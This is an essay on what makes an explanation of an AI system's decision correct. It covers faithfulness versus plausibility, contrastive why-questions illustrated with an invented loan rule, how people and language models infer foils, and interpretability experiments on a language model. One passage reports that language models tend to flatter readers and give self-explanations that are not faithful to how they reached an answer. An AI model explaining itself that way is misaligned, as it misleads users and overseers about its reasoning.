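# What should count as a correct explanation of an AI system's decision

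## What there is to explain, and who does the explaining

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account, meant for a person, of why the system produced a particular output. The "decision" may be a loan refusal, a diagnosis or an answer to a question. People want explanations for different reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the source of an error, and a loan applicant in the United States, where the lender must by law give the principal reasons for a refusal. The research field that tries to provide such explanations is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability".

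Many AI systems are neural networks, which produce each output through a very long calculation. Any explanation short enough for a person to read leaves out most of that calculation, and it may be wrong in ways the reader cannot notice. This raises the question of what a short explanation must get right to count as correct.

### Why the weights do not answer the question

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers go in (pixel values, an applicant's income, an encoding of some text), pass through layers of simple units that multiply, add and transform them, and come out as a score or a probability. A training procedure gradually adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Because the weights are learned this way rather than set by hand, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde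 and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as "grown".

A model's weights do not necessarily settle how to explain its decisions, even though they are exact and, for some systems, public. In October 2026, for example, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can recompute any of its outputs step by step.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a person can have all of this and understand very little. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines well. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs except by pointing at the weights. They attribute this difficulty to whether a system can be compressed into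 a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found a short set of rules for strong play at Go, and any handful of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that do complicated things to resemble Go, because most of what these networks learn is miscellaneous facts about a complicated world. This is a conjecture, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks have short descriptions.

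There is also a more mechanical reason, set out in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*. In a linear formula each input contributes separately, but in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so a single weight has no meaning that a reader could look up. Labelling the units does not solve this problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

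Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whom Páez is answering, think the list of weights is still an explanation. They hold that an explanation remains one however complex it is, and that if the output follows deductively from the weights and the input, then the weights and the input explain it. Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, which seems wrong for a model that anyone can download. His better objection is that a description of one network is a long conjunction of particular facts, with none of the generality of a scientific law. But this dispute matters less to the person asking than it might appear. Erasmus and colleagues concede that a longer account may be harder to understand, and an applicant who receives a trillion numbers still doesn't understand the refusal, whether or not the numbers count as an explanation.

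### Three sources of explanations

Someone therefore has to produce a shorter account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this: fitting an account from outside the system, studying the mechanism inside it, and asking the system itself.

An analyst can explain a decision from outside, by varying the input and watching the output without examining the system's internals. The result may be a set of feature scores, which rate how much each input feature mattered, or a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the complex one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes LIME, a widely used method that combines the two by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour near a single case and reading the scores off that model. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, imitate the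 whole system.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a scoring procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for loan refusals. It works as follows:

- Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, for instance several measures of credit history into one.
- Pick a reference profile that the lender would approve.
- Starting from the reference, switch the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and record how far the score moves at each switch.
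- Repeat this for every possible order of switching and average the movements for each factor.
- Give the factors with the largest averages as the reasons for refusal.

The averaging applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it.

These methods are practical, and Barez and colleagues recommend them for debugging and first-pass audits. Their main reservation is that a feature score shows which inputs mattered but not how the network used them. Different methods can also give substantially different scores for the same decision, and some have turned out to be insensitive to the network's parameters, which is alarming for methods meant to describe the network. On surrogates, Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that one with perfect fidelity would be the original model. Every surrogate therefore misrepresents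 the original model somewhere, and whether that is a legitimate idealization (a deliberate distortion, like treating gas particles as if they did not interact) is a separate question.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internal states and alter them to see whether the output changes. This can show that a component helps produce a decision, which scores fitted from outside the network cannot. Barez and colleagues rate this as the strongest evidence available, but they note that the work is slow and expensive and that its findings are often incomplete. For example, a researcher may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris and miss others that contribute to the same answer. They also point out that most methods trace the computation behind only a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviour of interest may span many.

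Many of these findings about the mechanism also come from a surrogate rather than directly from the network. As Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers usually train a surrogate with cleaner, more readable units to reproduce part of the network's computation, and then interpret the surrogate. In their tests, replacing one word of the input with a synonym often changed many of the surrogate's most active features. The underlying model was not perfectly steady either, so the surrogate was not responsible for all of this change.

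A language model can explain its own decision, either after giving its answer or in a chain of thought, a series of written steps that comes before the answer. These self-explanations are easy to produce and are written in ordinary language, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt their faithfulness for several reasons. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. And models tend to agree with or flatter the reader, which pushes their explanations towards what the reader expects.

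These are good reasons for suspicion, but self-explanations do contain some information about the system, however it gets there. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a system's behaviour better after reading its self-explanations, and that for the best systems the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

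### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how far it states what actually produced the decision, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two, and argued that this was dangerous because an explanation can have either property without the other.

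Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a text generator that developers attach to an existing model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns what human explanations look like, but nothing guarantees that its output reflects the model's calculation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation from such a generator, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest this may be the worst case.

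*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) shows how the gap can arise during training. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with a particular type of garment. Networks trained on these images used the shortcuts, since their accuracy dropped when the researchers made the squares random. The researchers then tried two groups of remedies. The first acted on the explanation, rewarding networks whose feature scores were concentrated on the garment. This shifted the scores toward the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by 1.6 points at most. The second changed the training images, for instance by showing the garment alone, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither group reliably made the explanations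 more faithful. Someone looking only at the improved feature scores would have concluded that the shortcut problem was largely solved.

The same set-up shows how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. A faithful account of the original network would have had to mention the coloured square, which is an absurd reason for calling something a shoe. *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers that combine text and images, contains an example from a working system: the explanation "yes because it is black and white" matched the classifier's output but had little in common with the human-written one. This is only limited evidence of faithfulness, because the paper measures faithfulness by agreement with the classifier's output, and an explanation can agree with the output while giving the wrong reason for it.

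So nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the mechanism loses information, so it will depart from what the system does on some inputs, and no explanation would pass a strict test. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which systems and on which inputs. This seems right, although it leaves open how much faithfulness is enough.

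### Three things "correct" can mean

People who call an explanation correct may mean that it is true of the system, that it answers the question asked, or that it is useful to the asker. Sun's division into faithfulness, plausibility and utility is similar. But plausibility is not a kind of correctness, because a reader can be convinced of something false.

Faithfulness measures whether an explanation is true of the system, so the explanation must contain a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues observe that many do not. Suppose a diagnostic system flags an infection whenever a patient has a fever or a high white cell count, and a particular patient has both. Highlighting only the fever could mean that the fever was sufficient for the result, which is true, or that the result depended on the fever, which is false because the cell count alone would have produced it. No one can check whether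 the explanation is faithful until someone settles which of these the highlighting means.

A true statement can still fail to answer the question. If a patient asks why the system suggested pneumonia rather than bronchitis, "because you have a cough" may accurately report something the system used, but a cough is just as much a sign of bronchitis. What counts as an answer depends partly on the alternative the person asking has in mind, which is called the foil.

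Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a faithful explanation may be too technical for its reader to act on. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights more and so perform better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

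Researchers disagree about how true an explanation must be to be useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Páez requires only that a surrogate be "true enough", and judges whether people understand a system by whether they can use it successfully. The random highlights do not refute Herrewijnen and colleagues, because the users in that case benefit from a warning and not from the content of the explanation. A user who believed the content and edited the highlighted words to change the answer would have no reason to expect success. Whether an explanation must be true seems to depend on what it is used for. Deciding whether to trust an output may not require true reasons, but trying to change the output by acting on the stated reasons generally does.

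### An invented loan decision

It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a real network is true, because nobody has the full mechanism in readable form. So the following example uses an invented lender whose rule fits on two lines, with income and debt both in thousands.

Score = income − 2 × debt, minus a further 20 if the postcode is flagged and debt is above 10.

Approve if the score is 0 or more; otherwise refuse.

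The deduction of 20 applies only when an applicant has both a flagged postcode and a debt above 10. Anna has an income of 40, a debt of 12 and a flagged postcode. Subtracting twice her debt from her income leaves 40 − 24 = 16. She meets both conditions for the deduction, so her score is 16 − 20 = −4, and the lender refuses her. Three other people apply to the same lender.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Postcode flagged | Calculation | Score | Decision |
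|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 12 | yes | 40 − 24 − 20 | −4 | refused |
| Ben | 40 | 12 | no | 40 − 24 | 16 | approved |
| Carla | 44 | 12 | yes | 44 − 24 − 20 | 0 | approved |
| Dan | 20 | 15 | yes | 20 − 30 − 20 | −30 | refused |

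## Settling which question the explanation must answer

If Anna asks the lender why it refused her, even an employee who knows the whole rule has to decide what to tell her. The employee could mention her postcode, her income or her debt, and each would be a true answer to a question she might have meant. Anyone who gives or judges an explanation therefore has to work out what the question was first. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) offered a theory of what a why-question consists of and what it takes to answer one.

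### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen borrows an example of a fatal road accident from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. A physician explains the death by a haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by defective brakes and a city planner by tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but van Fraassen thinks nobody can simply add their answers together, because the planner considers what would have happened with a clearer view and the same brakes, while the carriage-builder keeps the shrubbery and considers better brakes.

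He concludes that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question do not fully determine what the person is asking. Three things together do:

- The topic is the statement that the asker wants explained, for example that the lender refused Anna.
- The contrast class is the topic together with the alternatives that the asker has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it and did not hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question and a poor one to the first.
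- The relevance relation is the kind of factor that may count as an answer. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants a purpose, such as "we're expecting company". If the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to hear about the switch and the current.

Van Fraassen writes the question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. The word "because" adds only that A is the kind of factor that R allows.

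Anyone who asks a why-question therefore assumes that the topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that some true statement of the relevant kind exists. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the right response is to correct the question. If Anna had asked why the lender refused her and not Dan, the employee should have told her that it refused Dan too.

The assumption that an answer exists can also be false. In van Fraassen's example, physics can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at that moment. Similarly, language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities the network has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Someone may be able to explain why one answer had a probability of 60 per cent, but nothing in the prompt or the weights will explain why the model gave that answer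 today and another one yesterday.

Van Fraassen also proposes three criteria for judging an answer. The first is whether A is likely to be true, given what the people in the conversation already accept.

The second is how far A favours the topic over its alternatives. Judging this requires setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise its probability is already 1 and no answer could raise it. The best answer, combined with the remaining background knowledge, implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. A weaker answer may still shift the probabilities in the topic's favour, and it can do so even while making the topic less likely. Suppose ten of a thousand possible outcomes have a probability of 0.099 each, the other 990 share the remaining 0.01, and one of the ten occurs. An answer that gives this outcome a probability of 0.09 and every other outcome about 0.001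 lowers its probability slightly, but still favours it, because it was tied with nine others and is now far more probable than any other.

The third criterion compares A with other possible answers, which may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make A irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower overall admission rate than men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to help explain why the university turned Janet down. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women had applied more often than men to departments that admitted few applicants. Once someone knows which department Janet applied to, her sex adds nothing to the explanation, so the department is the better answer.

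Van Fraassen has less confidence in these criteria than in the rest of the theory. He offers no formula for weighing them against each other, and admits he cannot say much about which background knowledge to set aside. These gaps matter little for a lender with a two-line rule but a good deal for a neural network, because the second criterion relies on general knowledge of how the system behaves, which people usually lack.

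### Explaining a contrast

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is." His answer may have been true, but as Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, it explained why he robbed banks and not other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

The choice of foil sometimes decides whether a question has an answer. Paresis is a disease that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis. Van Fraassen imagines a mother who asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has it. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose somebody learns that every member of the son's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, and then asks why he has paresis. The foils are now the other members, and nobody has an answer.

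David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. When someone asks a contrastive question, about why one event happened rather than another, he thought they want to know something in the causal history of the actual event that would not have been in the history of the alternative, had it happened instead. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford.

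Peter Lipton, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), objected that this test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, Monash's invitation would still pass the test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lipton proposed a "difference condition": to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. If both universities invited Lewis, Oxford's invitation is a corresponding event, so Monash's invitation fails the condition.

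Lipton applied the condition to paresis. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so it is doubtful whether syphilis explains why Jones has paresis rather than not. But syphilis does explain why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, if Smith never had syphilis. Explaining a contrast can therefore be easier than explaining the fact alone.

The difference between Lewis's test and Lipton's matters for Anna. Suppose she asks why the lender refused her rather than Ben, and the employee mentions her debt of 12. This answer passes Lewis's test, because her debt would have played no part in a refusal of Ben. It rightly fails Lipton's, because Ben also has a debt of 12, so the debt doesn't explain why the lender treated them differently.

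*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) turns a version of Lipton's idea into a problem for a computer. One motivating example is explaining why two people with similar backgrounds received different credit-risk levels. The program takes two cases with different outcomes and looks for three statements: one true of the first case, one true of the second, and one true of both. The shared statement must guarantee the first outcome when combined with the statement about the first case, and the second outcome when combined with the statement about the second. Of all the sets that meet these conditions, the program picks the shortest, breaking ties by putting as much as possible into the shared statement.

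For Anna and Ben, the first two statements are that her postcode is flagged and that his is not, and the shared statement is that both have an income of 40 and a debt of 12. The shared statement is part of the explanation because, with a debt of 10 or less, a flagged postcode would not have changed Anna's outcome. "Because of your postcode" is therefore true only given her other details. Geibinger and colleagues also prove that finding the shortest set is at least as hard as problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method, so we shouldn't count on an exact solution for a large network.

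### Three true answers for Anna

Anna's question has a different answer for each comparison she might have in mind.

| Anna compared with | Score and decision | What is the same | What differs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 16, approved | income 40, debt 12 | his postcode is not flagged | her postcode |
| Carla | 0, approved | debt 12, flagged postcode | income of 44 | her income |
| Anna with a debt of 10 | 40 − 20 = 20, approved (no deduction for the postcode, because her debt is not above 10) | income 40, flagged postcode | debt of 10 | her debt |

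All three answers are true and compatible. Anna's postcode explains why she fared worse than Ben, but not why she fared worse than Carla, who also has a flagged postcode. If Anna was asking about Ben, an employee who mentions her debt says something true about the rule but still answers her question wrongly.

The last row compares Anna with an imaginary version of herself. Geibinger and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the asker supplies only one case and asks why it was refused rather than approved. The foil is then just the other outcome, which does not single out an answer for Anna. An unflagged postcode, an income of 44 or a debt of 10 would each have led to approval. Each changes one input, so looking for the fewest changes leaves the three tied.

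The relevance relation, meaning the kind of answer Anna wants, breaks the tie. If she wants to know what to do before she applies again, only things she can change are relevant, and her debt is a likely candidate. She would also need to know how far to reduce it, because with a debt of 11 her score would be 40 − 22 − 20 = −2 and the lender would refuse her again. If she suspects that the lender treats her neighbourhood unfairly, she is asking about the postcode, and a lender that prefers to talk about her debt can do so without saying anything false. If she wants to know why the lender flags postcodes at all, none of the three answers helps, because the rule does not include the lender's purpose.

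Feature scores still need a foil. In the scoring procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine, the reference profile is the foil, whether or not the applicant would have chosen it. If Ben is the reference, the postcode accounts for the entire 20-point difference between his score and Anna's, but if Carla is the reference, income accounts for the entire 4-point difference between her score and Anna's. An applicant who sees only the list of reasons cannot tell which comparison produced it.

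These comparisons are easy because each foil differs from Anna in one respect. But Dan differs from Ben in income, debt and postcode. The flag took 20 points off Dan's score, but without it he would have scored −10 and the lender would still have refused him. So a factor can distinguish two applicants and lower the refused applicant's score without being a difference-maker, which is a factor that would have changed the decision if it alone had been different.

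### Can any truth explain any other?

The most serious criticism of van Fraassen's theory concerns the relevance relation, which he uses to deal with an old puzzle about a tower and its shadow. The length of the shadow is the height of the tower divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, so anyone who knows the angle can calculate the shadow from the height or the height from the shadow. Carl Hempel held that to explain a fact is to derive it from scientific laws and particular circumstances, and on that view both calculations are explanations. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow, and not the other way around.

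Van Fraassen responds with a short story. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at tea time. The owner, an elderly Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and the height determines the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower stands where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that its shadow would cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love, so he had to build it tall enough to do that. In her account the shadow explains the height. Van Fraassen infers that the direction of explanation can reverse when the asker's interest changes, here from physical causes to a person's desires.

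The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon attacked the theory in 1987. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, reports that Kitcher objected to the story on the grounds that the Chevalier's intention does the explaining, not the shadow itself. This seems right, since the Chevalier must have formed the intention before there was any shadow. Cani grants that van Fraassen did not solve the original puzzle, but thinks that he reinterpreted it and solved the new version. The story does at least illustrate how someone can use the same sentence to ask about the sun or about a man's motives. Van Fraassen does not dwell on the fact that the Chevalier and the housemaid disagree about why he chose that height, and that no change of context would make both of them right.

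Kitcher and Salmon's main objection is that, without limits on the relevance relation, any truth can explain any other. Kitcher's proof starts with any two true statements, for example that the lender refused Anna and that the Seine flows through Paris. The refusal is the topic, and the contrast class contains the refusal and its denial. The relevance relation is defined to hold only between the statement about the Seine and this question. The question's presuppositions are then all true, and its only direct answer is that the lender refused Anna because the Seine flows through Paris.

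Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial case. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the planets' positions could then count as the answer. Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen must either let any true statement count as an explanation or add constraints on relevance relations. If he adds constraints, he must accept that theories have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the phenomena, a view he rejects.

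Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that the objection overlooks a constraint van Fraassen sets. Following Alan Richardson, they point to van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines the range of relevant factors, and context only determines which of them apply. Astrology is not accepted science, so people today should reject the Kennedy question instead of answering it. Cani defends van Fraassen against Kitcher's proof in the same way.

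This is a fair reading of van Fraassen, although the constraint appears in his discussion of causation and not in his formal definition, which still allows any relation. The constraint also makes relevance depend on what people accept. Lloyd and Anderson endorse this consequence. They say that a person with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the Kennedy question, and that people can identify objective relations only through accepted theories.

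For an AI system this standard is too weak, because what people accept about a particular network is often incomplete and sometimes false. Suppose the lender's staff wrongly believe that their model ignores postcodes. This standard would let them dismiss Anna's question about her postcode just as they would dismiss astrology. Yet they could discover their mistake by changing the postcode on Anna's application and running the model again, whereas nobody can move the planets to see whether Kennedy lives. For AI decisions, then, a factor should count as relevant only if it actually plays a part in producing the decision, whatever anyone believes about it. This amounts to accepting the second half of Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma, which someone who does not share van Fraassen's general philosophy of science can do without difficulty.

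Salmon hoped to find an objective standard of this kind in Peter Railton's idea of an "ideal explanatory text", a complete account of how an event came about. On Railton's view, as Lloyd and Anderson describe it, a short explanation is explanatory to the extent that it helps people accurately answer questions about the complete text. For most events nobody will ever have the complete text, but for a neural network, the weights, the input and a record of the calculation come fairly close to one. They are still not an explanation by themselves, for a reason van Fraassen gives. An omniscient being, he says, would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but would have no explanation, in our sense, until it took an interest in something specific.

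### Whether the answer has to be true

These arguments favour a moderate position, on which context determines which question is being asked, but not whether an answer to it is true. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that in a thoroughgoing pragmatic theory, explanations keep a contextual element even after the context is made explicit. The moderate position is not pragmatic in that sense, because once Anna has said "rather than Ben, who earns and owes the same as I do" and has made clear that she wants to know about the rule, the correct answer no longer depends on who is asking.

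Van Fraassen's theory is compatible with this position, since he too counts a direct answer as true only if the statement after "because" is true. Cani argues that one can even combine the theory with realism, the view that science describes how things really are. Ernest Rutherford described the inside of the atom to explain how alpha particles scatter. Physicists wanted a description of small-scale structure because of their shared beliefs, but that description could still be literally correct.

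In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez challenges the moderate position by relaxing the demand for truth. Páez does not follow van Fraassen, however, and says that van Fraassen's theory lacks any sort of objectivity. Philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, partly so that discarded theories such as Ptolemy's astronomy would not count as explaining anything. Páez thinks that explanations of opaque networks cannot meet this requirement, because randomness enters the networks' training and even someone who has all the weights cannot trace a particular success or failure to a particular causal path. Páez concludes that researchers should aim for understanding, which does not require everything to be true. Some philosophers require only that the central statements be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls many of science's false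 models and idealizations "felicitous falsehoods", because they give people access to facts that they could not otherwise grasp.

Páez also has a practical reason for the change. A doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model will not become a computer scientist, and many researchers build explanations that suit only themselves. Whether an explanation helps depends on the background knowledge and interests of the people who will use it.

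The practical point is good, and the moderate position can accept all of it. The argument from inaccessible truths is weaker. Even if nobody can find out why a network reached a decision, it doesn't follow that an incorrect explanation will do. The premise is also somewhat less plausible than when Páez wrote, because researchers can now alter a network's internal states and sometimes identify components that help produce an answer.

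The appeal to useful falsehoods is harder to dismiss. Suppose we approximate the invented lender's rule with a surrogate, "approve if income is at least twice the debt". It matches the lender's decisions for Ben, Carla and Dan but not for Anna. If Dan asks why the lender refused him rather than Ben, the surrogate gives an adequate explanation, because Dan's debt is too high for his income and that is enough for a refusal under the real rule too. If Anna asks why it refused her rather than Ben, the surrogate is useless, as is any other that omits the postcode, because it would have to treat her and Ben alike.

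So an explanation can contain falsehoods and still answer a question correctly, as long as they do not affect the contrast the asker cares about. This is close to the view that only the central statements must be true, but it adds that the question determines which ones are central. On that reading, Páez and the moderate position mostly agree. They would disagree only if Páez counted an account as adequate when the user felt it helped but it was false about the contrast itself.

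In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues show one way to separate the two tasks in practice. They first build what they call a theory of a classifier, a set of rules that must agree with every output observed so far, predict new outputs well enough and allow revision when an output contradicts them. They then use these rules to answer different questions at different levels of detail. The approach takes its name from van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need only be right about what people can observe.

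Müller and colleagues recognise that this standard would be too low if it covered only the system's outputs, because rules can reproduce those outputs without reflecting how the system works. They therefore restrict the rules to inputs that a separate method scores as important, which makes their theory only as faithful as the scores.

### Working out an unstated foil

People rarely state their foil, so whoever answers has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people infer it and whether language models do so in the same way. They wrote five short scenarios about everyday actions, with three versions of each, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the asker had in mind, such as opening the window instead of turning on the air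 conditioning.

Three other groups of about 50 people each read the same scenarios and answered different questions. One group, which did not yet know what Sally had done, chose what could happen next. Another chose the event closest to what she did. The last chose what could have happened instead. The researchers then checked which group's choices best predicted the foils the original group picked.

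| Judgment | Correlation with the chosen foils | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 | 33% |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

People thus seem to choose the foil by considering what the asker, who knows the outcome, would have expected in its place. Knowing the outcome changes these expectations. In one version of the window scenario, a man called Frank wants cooler air, so beforehand a reader might expect him to act. Once the reader knows that Sally opened the window, the natural contrast is that she might have turned on the air conditioning, which would have worked better. The three judgments overlapped a great deal, so their effects are difficult to separate precisely. But a second analysis, based on individual choices, also found that the last judgment predicted foils best, and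 that expectations formed before the outcome predicted them worse than an even guess.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models and collected 50 responses from each model for every version and task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 versions, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. With three options, guessing would match in about 5 of the 15.

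The models did worse on a measure that accounts for how often people chose each option, where a lower score is better. Predicting one half of the human participants' choices from the other half's scored 0.86, while the models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. Even the best model did worse than an even split among the three options, which would have scored about 1.10, probably because the models kept giving the same option where people were divided. No model's own expectations predicted its individual foil choices better than an even guess, so the better matches do not show that a model was reasoning about what the asker expected.

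This evidence comes from a small set of scenarios about human actions, with a fixed list of foils. Two of the models are small, and models stronger than all four have since appeared. Still, even the model that agreed most with people chose a different foil from them in a fifth of the versions, and people did not always agree with each other.

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions. The explainer can state it too. If the lender's reply begins "compared with an applicant who has your income and debt but lives elsewhere", Anna can see whether it addresses her question, and ask again if it does not. An explicit foil also gives an overseer a specific comparison to test, for instance when a language model's output gives a reason for choosing one option over another.

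### Questions about the system and questions about the world

An explainer can identify the right foil and still mistake the topic. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient has pneumonia rather than bronchitis, and receives a list of the features that led a diagnostic system to choose pneumonia. Even if the list is faithful to the system, it explains the system's output, while the doctor asked about the patient's illness. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that scientists risk this mistake when they use explanations of a model to learn about the world. They check that the model's predictions match what happens, and that the explanation matches the model. Neither check shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes, because a model can predict an illness from something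 that merely accompanies it.

Oh and Jin think better checks of the same two kinds would not help, because even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation might work differently from the thing it predicts. They accept that the explanation can suggest a hypothesis, if support for it comes from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. The risk of confusion is smaller with a loan, because the lender's rule caused the refusal. But if the lender tells Anna that her postcode counted against her, she learns how the rule treats people in her postcode, but not whether they repay their loans.

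## Checking the account against the mechanism

Once Anna's question is clear, someone has to check whether the answer is true of the system. For a neural network, the natural test is to compare what the explanation predicts with what the network outputs. An explanation that fails is wrong, but one that passes may also be wrong, because different procedures can produce the same outputs.

Even the lender's rule allows this. A program could apply it in either of two ways:

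- Work out the deduction (20 or 0). Subtract it and twice the debt from the income, and approve if the result is 0 or more.
- Work out a required income (twice the debt, plus 20 where the deduction would apply). Approve if the applicant earns at least that much.

The two programs make the same decision on every possible applicant. But the first calculates a score, while the second calculates a required income, so a correct description of one program's steps would be wrong for the other.

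Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and agreement on the steps in between "explanatory faithfulness". They define an explanation's explanatory faithfulness, over some range of inputs, as how closely the internal states it gives for each layer match the model's actual states at that layer. This faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

The definition is hard to apply directly because an explanation mentions things like "the deduction", while a layer of a network contains a list of numbers. Checking whether the two match requires a translation between them, and most of the difficulties below come from choosing that translation.

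### The Dallas experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They checked whether Haiku had identified Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised a similar sentence.

Like most researchers who study a network's internal states, the researchers used a surrogate, a more readable substitute for part of the network. The surrogate has 30 million "features", few of which are active at any one time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers ran the prompt, traced which active features contributed to which others, and dropped the minor connections. They then labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related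 ones by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin".

At this stage the graph was only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it described the substitute. To test it, the researchers altered Haiku's own internal states:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states.
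- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.
- They ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The last result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. But Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "It worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is well supported but probably only part of the explanation.

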